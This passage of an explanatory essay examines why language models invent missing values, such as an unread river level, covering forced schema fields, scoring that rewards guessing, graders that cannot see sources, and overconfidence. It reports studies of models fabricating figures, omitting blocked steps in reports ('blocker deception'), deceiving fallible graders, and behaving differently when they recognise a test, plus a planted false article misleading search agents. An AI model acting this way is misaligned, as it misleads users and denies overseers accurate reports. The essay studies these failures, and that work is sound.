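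The models could refuse only because the schema was in the prompt and nothing enforced it. Usman therefore reran five of the open-weight models on the posts with constrained decoding. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of replies when the schema had no escape value and in 100% when it had one. In about 200 replies, they used the escape value 12 times for how controversial the post was, but never for the crowd's sentiment, themes or typical reaction. Usman reads this as evidence that the models recognised the option and avoided it where it mattered. The 12 cases are weak support for that reading, because nine came from one model and three of the five models never used the escape value.

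### From sentiments to numbers

The content that models invented in PhantomFill consisted of sentiments, themes, complaints and quotations, with no numbers. A required number, like a fixed list of moods, leaves no room for a caveat, so models seem likely to invent numbers too, though this is an inference.

*PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested how three models fill in numeric fields without tools. The models were asked to plan insertions and other changes to human DNA, and to return JSON with six quantities that only specialised software could supply, such as a safety score and the number of places where the edit might go wrong. One prompt told them to fill in their "best numeric estimate" for each field. The other told them to write "REFUSE" for any value they could not determine without a tool.

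| Model | Invented when asked for an estimate | Invented when told to write "REFUSE" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B (NVIDIA) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 97.1% | 2.1% |

Each percentage covers 240 fields. For one edit, the models gave the same suitability score as 0.78, 0.94 and 5.

The test shows that models readily put invented numbers into JSON, but it doesn't show that the JSON format caused them to. The test had no prose version for comparison, and a model asked for its best estimate is partly following instructions when it guesses. The scoring counted every such number as fabrication because no reply marked its number as an estimate.

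Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It refused every required form about an unseen crowd but invented 237 of 240 numbers about DNA. The difference could come from the subject, the request for an estimate, or the software each researcher used to access the model. The PhantomFill result alone would badly mislead a reader about how Haiku handles numeric fields.

Two papers on financial documents describe the same kind of error, but neither tests the effect of the format. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) found that when a receipt did not show its total, models tried to add up the items and made mistakes. In an example from *LAVA* (2026), a document gave no start date. The form allowed the system to mark the date as absent, but the system marked it as present and entered the payment date.

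Such inventions can be much rarer in ordinary use. *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs* describes a model that looked for 38 details about each sensor in scientific papers. It typically supplied about one detail per sensor that the paper did not report, a median rate of 2.63%. That rate is low partly because it is a share of all 38 details, including those the paper did report. If a paper left out ten details and the model invented one of them, it would have invented 10% of the missing details.

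### When a list has to be longer than the facts

A schema can also require a minimum number of entries. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open-weight models real documents, such as emails, receipts and job advertisements, and asked for a list of items. In one example, an email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

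These results are for documents with fewer items than the minimum of three or five.

| Minimum length | Lists with too many entries |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Stated in the schema | 55.4% |
| Enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% |
| Enforced, with "N/A" as an allowed entry | 51.0% |

Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, so a program that checks whether each entry appears in the source would miss about half of them. The same could happen with numbers. If a form asked for at least three flood peaks and the page listed one, a model could add the warning level and the record level, which are also on the page. Barali and Paudel did not test that, because each of their entries was a single piece of text.

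When a reply doesn't fit the schema, many programs send it back to the model with the error message. This made the problem worse. The share of lists with too many entries rose from 10.0% on the first try to 69.0% after the error message for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 14.0% to 78.3% for Kimi K3. The program had sent back the short replies, many of which were short because the document contained nothing more. Adding a line to say that fewer entries were fine removed the effect on average, but the models then missed 24.3% of the real items instead of 17.0%.

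### Why an escape value may go unused

The developer can easily add an escape value to the Mill Bridge schema by changing the type of the level from "number" to "number or null". A model that has no level to report can then return null and still match the schema, but it may not do so.

Open-weight models nearly always ignored the escape value in PhantomFill, but often used "N/A" in Barali and Paudel's test. Usman describes PhantomFill's escape value simply as one of the allowed entries. Barali and Paudel also told the models when to write "N/A", and some of their models were larger. In PEN-STACK, the prompt that produced almost no invented numbers also specified exactly when to write "REFUSE". So the prompt's wording probably matters as well as the schema.

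Small models sometimes need more than clear wording. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, asked three Qwen3 models (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B) to choose one of ten tools, or answer "None" if none was suitable. The prompt explained the "None" option, and the constrained decoding allowed it. Even so, constrained decoding lowered the share of correct "None" answers, compared with free replies, in four of six combinations of model and language, by 29.5 percentage points in the worst case. It also helped the models pick the right tool when there was one. The constraint seems to have pushed them towards naming a tool whether or not one was suitable.

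Even a recent commercial model can fail to report missing results on a form that has a place for them. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 records of work in which a broad database query had never returned its results. The model had to answer a question that depended on that query, then fill in a form with a section for unresolved matters. It reported that nothing was unresolved in 71 cases, and in 70 when the test was repeated. When Rocchia asked directly whether any results were missing, the model answered yes every time.

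The form helped somewhat. It mentioned the missing results in 29 cases, compared with 5 for a shorter form without that section. But in the repeat, the ordinary answer also mentioned the gap whenever the form did, so checking the form would not have revealed any missing results that the answer left out.

Some developers tell the model to use filler values instead. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, does this for required values that the model can't find. Unless the schema has a default, a text field gets one or more # signs, which are clearly not data. A field with a fixed list of options gets the first option. If the Mill Bridge form had a status field with the options "normal", "warning" and "flood", a model following that rule would report "normal" for a page with no reading.

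### What an instruction can fix

If the format allows an honest answer, a short instruction can make a large difference. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a November pilot study that used questions the supplied material only partly answered. In one example, an imagined student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The material might cover only the first two. The models replied in prose, and a judging model assessed each part separately.

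When the prompt only introduced the reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts of the question that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say so when it did not cover part of the question, and the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Haiku was evidently already capable of leaving those parts unanswered. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which now failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

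With a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rates with the instruction were 2% and 9%. Haiku's zero is therefore not exact, but the drop is far too large to depend on the choice of judge. Sonnet also found unsupported additions in 17% to 19% of the covered parts, many of which made the material sound more certain than it was. For example, the material said that most programmes required a score of 6.5, but one answer gave 6.5 as "the score needed". The number is correct, but the answer would mislead a student applying to one of the other programmes.

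PhantomFill also tested an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. When models answered in prose, the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models. Opus mostly refused with or without it. Only Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, changed completely, from fabricating every time to returning null in every field.

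Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. In Mohammadi's, an instruction nearly stopped the model from filling gaps in its prose answers, but in Usman's, where the schema required a value, an instruction had no effect. This would be expected if an instruction works only when the reply format lets the model admit that it lacks the value. The comparison is loose, though, because the subjects and instructions differed, and Usman ran the instruction test only ten times per model.

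*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) suggests that structured output and instructions can work together. Its JSON format let small models choose between "answer" and "abstain" and leave the answer empty. According to Mohammadi, explicitly telling the models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading.

None of these studies varied both the required field and the instruction while keeping the model and the missing number the same. The Mill Bridge page would be enough to test this. A researcher could ask for the level in prose, in a field that accepts only numbers, and in a field that also accepts null, and try each version with and without an instruction on when to report a reading as missing.

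## Why training favours a guess over an admission

Claude Haiku 4.5 left gaps unfilled once it was instructed to. Training largely determines whether a model reports a gap without such an instruction, and it has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, its developer turns it into an assistant, partly by scoring its replies and making the high-scoring kinds more likely.

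Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both stages of training favour guessing. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Errors that start in pretraining

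A model does well in pretraining if its output resembles the training text. Biographies usually give the subject's birthday and hardly ever say that the writer doesn't know it. A model that has learned this pattern will continue "Adam Kalai was born on" with a date, even if it never saw the right one. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate ordinary text very poorly.

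Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on errors by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a list of statements in which half the entries are true and half are false. The model labels each entry according to how likely it would be to write it. An entry counts as true if that probability is above 1/F, where F is the number of plausible false statements. If T is the number of true statements, then:

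```
errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in judging − T/F − δ
```

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels true and how often those statements occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

For a person whose birthday the model has never seen, one date is true and 364 are false, so T is 1 and F is 364. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below 1/364, so it labels every date false. It is right about the false half of the list and wrong about the true half, so its judging error rate is 50%. It labels nothing true, so δ is zero. The limit is then 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often a blind guess at a birthday is wrong (364 times out of 365).

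The formula also shows where pretraining need not cause errors. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so a good model can tell correct from incorrect spellings almost perfectly. Because its judging errors are close to zero, the formula's minimum for its writing errors is also close to zero.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already argued that a model which predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. They estimate how many from the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an old statistical method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birds recorded in a wood belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs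 to a new species is also about a fifth. In the same way, if many facts occur only once in the training data, many others are probably missing from it.

### The score for "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because the main tests for comparing models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of not knowing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (programming tasks).

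Suppose a test asks for the level at Mill Bridge to the nearest 10 cm, without supplying the page, and 25 levels are equally plausible. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero. A guess has a 4% chance of being right, so it earns 0.04 points on average. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 4 points and give about 96 wrong levels, yet it would outscore a model that always said "I don't know".

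Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. Model A indicates when an answer is uncertain, and Model B always guesses. In the example below, each model can answer 50 of 100 questions without guessing, and each of Model B's guesses on the other 50 has a 4% chance of being right.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Usual score | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
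| Model A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model B | 52 | 48 | 0 | 52 | 4 |

An examiner can choose the penalty so that answering pays only above a certain level of confidence, t. The penalty for an error is then t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average score is:

```
p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)  =  (p − t)/(1 − t)
```

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than t.

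| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for an error | Average score at a 4% chance | Average score at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.04 | +0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.92 | +0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.84 | +0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.60 | −1.00 |

Even a very small penalty removes the advantage of a blind guess. With 25 equally likely answers, deducting 1/24 of a point per error reduces the average score from guessing to zero. The American SAT exam used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, which had the same effect. The best threshold for answering depends on how the answer will be used. A wrong river level does no harm in a pub quiz, but a farmer deciding whether to move cattle off a flood plain would want a high threshold.

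OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results for two real models much like A and B. Both took SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without web access. The last column is what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher than its successor under the usual scoring. If each error took away one point, o4-mini would score −51 and its successor −4.

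Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored. They think adding more hallucination tests would do little, because a few such tests can't outweigh the many that penalise admissions of uncertainty. They quote a 2025 review of the field that found hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction".

### How much the scoring explains

Published test scores are linked only indirectly to the reward a model gets during training. Companies may prefer versions of a model that score well, and they may train on tasks that are marked in the same way. Kalai and colleagues write only that optimising for these tests "may" foster hallucinations. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-thinking-mini counts against any stronger claim, because the model scored slightly lower on SimpleQA than the one it replaced.

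Post-training also removes some false statements. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. People rating replies can easily recognise these, but they would not know whether a river stood at 2.87 m or 3.42 m this morning, so the improvement may not extend to exact figures.

A penalty for errors also works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. The probabilities it assigns to digits tend to be low when it invents a value but can be high when it misreads one, so a penalty would probably reduce invention more than misreading.

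### A forgotten birthday and a missing river level

Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis covers models that search for and retrieve documents, but the part about pretraining applies less well to a missing document than to a forgotten fact.

A model asked "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" has to judge its own memory, because the question doesn't show whether the model has the answer. At Mill Bridge, by contrast, the payload has two dashes where the reading should be, and a model can learn to recognise whether a page contains a current level, as it learns spelling. If "true" in the formula means "supported by the payload", a good model's error rate in judging what is true could be close to zero, and the mathematics would not imply that it must invent a level.

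The scoring half applies only weakly. A half-remembered fact can give a model good odds of guessing correctly, as when someone who knows roughly when a bridge opened might get the year right one time in five. But in the earlier example of a missing reading, the model would write the true level, 3.42 m, only about once in 400 answers. Guessing would earn an average of 0.0025 points, which is more than zero but a weak incentive.

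A likelier cause is that training tasks rarely include a broken page, because people who write questions for models usually make sure the questions have answers. A model that has seen only working tools has never been rewarded for reporting a failed read, so it has had little chance to learn when to report one. This is an inference, but it would explain why the targeted training described below works so well.

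Giving an outdated value is more like guessing at a forgotten fact, because the answer may still be right. In a dry week the river's level may hardly change, so yesterday's reading could easily be right to the nearest 10 cm. A test that marks only the final figure would then often reward a model for presenting an old reading as current.

### When the grader can't see the page

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same task, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that compares the reply with a known answer. In one common method, a reply becomes more likely if it scores above the average of the replies to that task and less likely if it scores below.

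Suppose a model writes eight replies to the question about Mill Bridge after receiving the page with the two dashes. Six give an invented level, and two report that the reading is missing. How training changes the model depends on how the grader scores these replies.

| Grader | Score for each invented level | Score for each honest report | What becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that has the true level, 3.42 m | 0 | 0 | Neither |
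| A model that sees only the question and the reply | 1 | 0 | Inventing a level |
| A model that also sees the payload and rewards honesty | 0 | 1 | Reporting the gap |

The program would occasionally reward a lucky guess. If each invented level has a 1 in 400 chance of being 3.42 m, this would happen in about one group of replies in 67. The grader that can't see the page rewards every invented level that looks reasonable, so it reinforces guessing much more strongly.

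A grader that catches most invented figures can still encourage a model to invent them. Suppose it gives 1 point for an invented figure it misses, 0 for one it catches, and 0.3 for an honest admission that the model couldn't read the source, because the admission seems unhelpful. Inventing a figure then scores higher on average if the grader catches fewer than 70% of the inventions.

OpenAI describes the same danger in the GPT-5 system card. Models may learn to trick "fallible graders", even when their own reasoning indicates uncertainty, because a successful trick earns a high reward. OpenAI calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, even if the model didn't intend to mislead. That would include presenting a river level as if it came from a page that never loaded.

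People who grade a model's replies can miss errors. OpenAI used a model with web access to check facts in ChatGPT's replies, and its verdicts agreed with people's 75% of the time. When they disagreed, OpenAI found that the model had tended to spot more errors than the people did. This was a test of finished assistants, but people who rate replies during training probably miss errors too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* states that training on human feedback rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. That is a fair description for figures the rater can't check, but it is too sweeping as a general claim, since a rater who knows the answer can mark a confident error down.

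### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Companies use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Maths and programming problems are convenient for this because a program can check the result. But nearly all such problems have a solution, so a model that replies "this can't be solved" would almost never get a point.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise questions they shouldn't answer. It gave 20 models 20 sets of questions, including questions with no known answer, a missing detail, a false premise or outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in maths and science, the subjects companies train reasoning models on most directly.

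*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem has a solution, but often don't tell the user when it has none. Wrong numbers may therefore come more from models failing to report that a problem has no solution than from failing to detect it. Training that never rewards models for admitting they can't answer could cause this behaviour.

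Kaynar found that the same models fabricated less with written reasoning than without it. This is compatible with the AbstentionBench result, which concerns the effect of training. Training could make a model less likely to abstain, and the model could still fabricate less when it has a chance to inspect the data.

Later results suggest that the damage is avoidable. OpenAI ran AbstentionBench on two of its reasoning models and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was 44% for o3 and 53% for the newer GPT-5-thinking, which still answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined. Recall also doesn't penalise a model for declining questions it could have answered, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

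The SimpleQA results are mixed too. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, left half the questions unanswered. The full-size GPT-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, and left only 5% unanswered. Without web access, it usually guessed when it didn't know, although OpenAI had trained it to be much more open about broken tools.

### Rewarding the admission

Some of that training used tasks that GPT-5-thinking could not complete. OpenAI placed the model in situations where earlier models had often made false claims, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not finish. There were three kinds:

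- Programming tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as a missing network connection or a job too large to finish.
- Questions that needed a tool, such as a web browser, when OpenAI had disabled the tool or made it return error codes.
- Requests with something important removed, such as a question about an image that wasn't there.

OpenAI then compared the model with o3. One test used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. The numbers are the percentages of replies that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

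| Test | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Chart questions without the chart | 87% | 9% |
| Programming tasks | 47% | 17% |

The chart test is the closest to the Mill Bridge case. In both, a user asks for a value, the model has nothing to read it from, and no error message appears. On the chart test, o3 misled the user in nearly nine out of ten replies.

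The rate for o3 with broken tools is surprisingly high given that Sethi's main model almost always reported a visible error, but the tests differ in several ways. Web questions are often about subjects a model knows something about, while Sethi's accounts and patients were fictional. OpenAI also chose settings in which its earlier models had done particularly badly.

These results are strong evidence that a model can become far more honest about missing data. They don't show how much of the change came from rewarding admissions, because GPT-5-thinking differed from o3 in many other ways. For example, OpenAI had also worked on its browsing and on factual errors in general, and the share of claims with an error in typical ChatGPT conversations fell by 65%. To measure the effect of the new reward, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without.

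The tests also closely resembled the training. Deceptive replies fell by 50 percentage points with broken tools and 78 with missing charts, but recall on AbstentionBench rose by only 9 points. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model learned more about the situations it had practised than about admitting ignorance in general. In the broken-tool tests, either OpenAI had disabled the tool or it returned an error code. A page that loads normally but shows two dashes in place of the reading might have been harder for the model.

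OpenAI looked for the same behaviour in conversations representative of real use, using a program that monitored the models' written reasoning. The program flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's. On an internal test set, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive replies. If it did equally well on real conversations, the false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%. If deception was rarer in real conversations than in the test set, a larger share of the flags would have been false alarms. The flagged replies include minor cases, such as leaving out citations that the system prompt required, so only some would have contained an unsupported figure.

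### Broken search and unreported obstacles in 2026

OpenAI used a simpler test of a broken tool in its September 2026 safety report for GPT-6 Astra. The model gets a task that normally needs a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't mention this. With both models set to maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In programming tasks chosen to provoke false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

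A ratio doesn't show how common a failure is. A fall from 50% to 5% and one from 1% to 0.1% are both tenfold, but only the second would let a user stop worrying. The ratio also can't be used to extend the o3 and GPT-5 results, because those counted deceptive replies, while this test counts missing acknowledgements. A model that answered correctly from memory without mentioning the broken search would fail this test.

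OpenAI ran these tests without the instructions its products normally include to prevent such behaviour, so failures should be rarer in ChatGPT. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so, as with GPT-5, the improvement can't be credited to a single change.

Progress since then has been uneven. Later in September, OpenAI reportedly cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model behaved deceptively and did not meet the company's safety standards. Moon (2026) summarises the *New York Times* report in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

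In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a separate section, "Blocker Deception".

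An omission of this kind can produce a wrong number even if the model makes nothing up. For example, a user might ask for a week's rainfall at Mill Bridge from seven daily files when Thursday's file is missing.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rainfall (mm) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Files the model could read (mm) | 2 | 0 | 5 | missing | 4 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

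A model that reports 12 mm and mentions the missing file has given an accurate partial answer. If it doesn't mention the missing file, the user will believe that only half the actual amount of rain fell. A grader that sees only the finished report might well prefer the one that leaves out the missing file. That could explain why such omissions increased, but OpenAI's results don't establish the cause.

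*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, treats the similar scores on the other alignment tests as a bad sign. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow, so a model that only matches its predecessor is falling behind. The system card gives some support for the expectation that tests will become more misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may report obstacles more reliably there than in ordinary work.

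OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its programming assistant, by adding instructions. Developers who connect the models to their own files and databases may have to write similar instructions themselves.

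## Why the wrong number sounds certain

If a model gives a figure without mentioning that the reading was missing, the reader can judge it only by the wording. "The River Hallow at Mill Bridge currently stands at 2.87 m" reads the same whether the model copied the level or guessed it.

A model's confidence can mean the probabilities it calculates while writing, the percentage it gives when someone asks how sure it is, or the tone of its prose. For the missing reading, these three could differ greatly.

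| Meaning of "confidence" | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability inside the model | About 0.5% for "2.87 m" |
| Stated confidence | "I'm 90% sure." |
| Tone | "The river currently stands at 2.87 m." |

Users don't normally see the probabilities. They can ask for a percentage, but the model writes "90%" the same way it writes "2.87 m", one token at a time, and nothing forces the percentage to match the probabilities that produced the river level. The model probably sounds certain largely because it learned from text such as gauge pages and news reports, which state river levels without hedging.

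### Ninety percent sure, sixty percent right

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often its answers are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%. It is well calibrated if 90 of them are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only 60 are.

A model's stated confidence varies from answer to answer, so researchers group the answers by stated confidence. In each group, they measure the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, to get the expected calibration error.

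| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 30 points |
| 50% | 50 | 22 (44%) | 6 points |

Here the error is (100 × 30 + 50 × 6) / 150, which is 22 points, or 0.22.

Good calibration alone doesn't show a reader which answers to trust. If a model said "60%" for each of 100 answers and got 60 right, its calibration would be perfect, but the percentage wouldn't help a reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Researchers measure that separately, by picking one right and one wrong answer at random and checking how often the right one has the higher confidence, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

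### Stated confidence when the sources are poor

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four small open models to answer questions using three passages that a search program had picked from Wikipedia, and to say how sure they were. The calibration error, averaged over four sets of questions, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. According to earlier work that the researchers cite, anything above 0.25 is unsatisfactory.

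They then gave two of the models the passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two other passages. Adding two irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence. Adding two passages that supported a wrong answer left confidence about the same, but calibration error rose by about a third. If irrelevant text has the same effect on web pages, the menus and notices on a page that lacks the river level could make a model's guess sound more certain.

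Liu and colleagues also trained models to judge whether the passages were useful and to answer from memory if none were. That makes sense for trivia, where a model may have memorised the answer, but it would be a bad approach for a live river level, which the model can't have memorised.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), later updated with tests from August 2026, found that larger commercial models were better calibrated. Four models answered 783 factual questions with and without web search. All the facts dated from before the models' training ended, so a model could in principle answer from memory.

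| Model | Right without search | Right with search | Calibration error without search | Calibration error with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Kale concludes that search made the models more accurate but also systematically overconfident. The claim of overconfidence doesn't fit the reported numbers. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so even if it had claimed to be 100% sure of every answer, its calibration error would have been only 0.093, not 0.17. The other three models' figures conflict in the same way, though Haiku's only narrowly. The calibration figures may cover a different set of answers, or the models may often have been too unsure of answers they got right. The gain in accuracy is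 large and plausible, but the effect of search on confidence is still unclear.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested what happens when a search finds a false figure. They generated 15,476 articles about imaginary laws, companies and events, and gave six OpenAI models a search tool and up to 100 rounds to use it. In half the runs, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results.

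| Model | Right without the false article | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either case.

One question was about the maximum fine per violation under an invented law. Four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million, while a planted article gave $8.7 million and cited a study that didn't exist. GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read accurate articles as well as the planted one and still gave the false figure.

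According to Shah and Ozgur, the models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy collapsed, and calibration worsened for all four models in the table. The prompt told the models to be sceptical and to compare sources where possible. The questions were answerable even with the false article present, since people using the same search tool got 93% right on a sample of 50.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. The test differs from a failed read because the $8.7 million was in the context, so a model that repeated it hadn't invented it, just as Google's summary had a source for its *Encanto* sequel. The test still matters for missing values because it shows that high stated confidence may mean only that the model found something to repeat.

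### What post-training does to confidence

Models that have only gone through pretraining can be well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence, rather than asking it for a percentage. If 35 of the 50 answers were "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. By this measure, pretrained models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning in writing, and small models did about as well as large ones.

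Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. If a model gives each answer in a group a 70% probability but only 60% of them are right, lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, and training tends to find such easy improvements.

Post-training often rewards something other than calibration. Suppose a model has good reason to think there is a 60% chance that a bridge opened in 1962 and a 40% chance that it opened in 1963. A well-calibrated model would answer 1962 in 60% of its attempts and 1963 in the rest. Now suppose training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one.

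| Strategy | Average score | Confidence measured by repeated asking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1962 in 60% of attempts | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 | 60% |
| Always answer 1962 | 0.60 | 100% |

Always answering 1962 scores better, so training pushes the model towards it. The model then gives the same answer every time but is still right on only 60% of questions like this one.

The measurements broadly fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the pretrained version and one trained to imitate example replies were better calibrated than one also trained to prefer some replies over others. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also describes worse calibration as a known effect of reinforcement learning that scores answers only as right or wrong.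 It proposes an extra reward for correct answers that agree with the model's other attempts and for wrong answers that disagree with them. This would make a guess easier to detect by asking the model again.

Learning from example replies may also make models overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that it did so in several open models on multiple-choice questions, whichever set of examples the developers had used. One study measured the probability the model gave to a letter such as B and the other measured the agreement between whole answers, so they don't directly contradict each other.

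*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) traces the basic finding to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which post-training harmed the model's calibration. It also describes two later findings relevant to asking an assistant "Are you sure?". Post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it. Human feedback can also teach a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user. If a user doubts the 2.87 m, the assistant may therefore offer unwarranted reassurance or quickly back down, and neither response would be evidence about the river.

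Even a well-calibrated model can sound certain when it is guessing. If it hasn't seen the river gauge reading, it might give a different level each time someone asks, but it could still begin every answer with "The river currently stands at".

### One warning in 5,111 replies

Sethi and colleagues tested how models reply when a read fails. Out of 5,111 replies, only one gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable. This is the most direct evidence of how models word their ordinary answers, since the experiments on calibration provide little evidence on that.

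Most replies correctly withheld the value, so they needed no hedging. When a model did give an unsupported value, it almost always stated it as fact.

Even if the judging model missed nine out of ten warnings, the true number would be only about ten in 5,111, or 0.2%.

If the page shows two dashes in place of the river level, a model that replies "about 2.87 m, but I'm not certain" has still invented the level, even with the warning. But an outdated reading can be useful if the model gives its age. "The latest reading I could get was 2.95 m, from yesterday" would tell a farmer something true about the river and show that the farmer needs a newer figure.

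### How readers judge an answer

People do respond to warnings when they get them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people a model's answers to questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal probabilities.

The table shows how well those probabilities and the participants' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, using the test in which guessing scores 50%. In this part of the study, participants read the models' normal explanations.

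| Model | Its internal probabilities | People reading its explanations |
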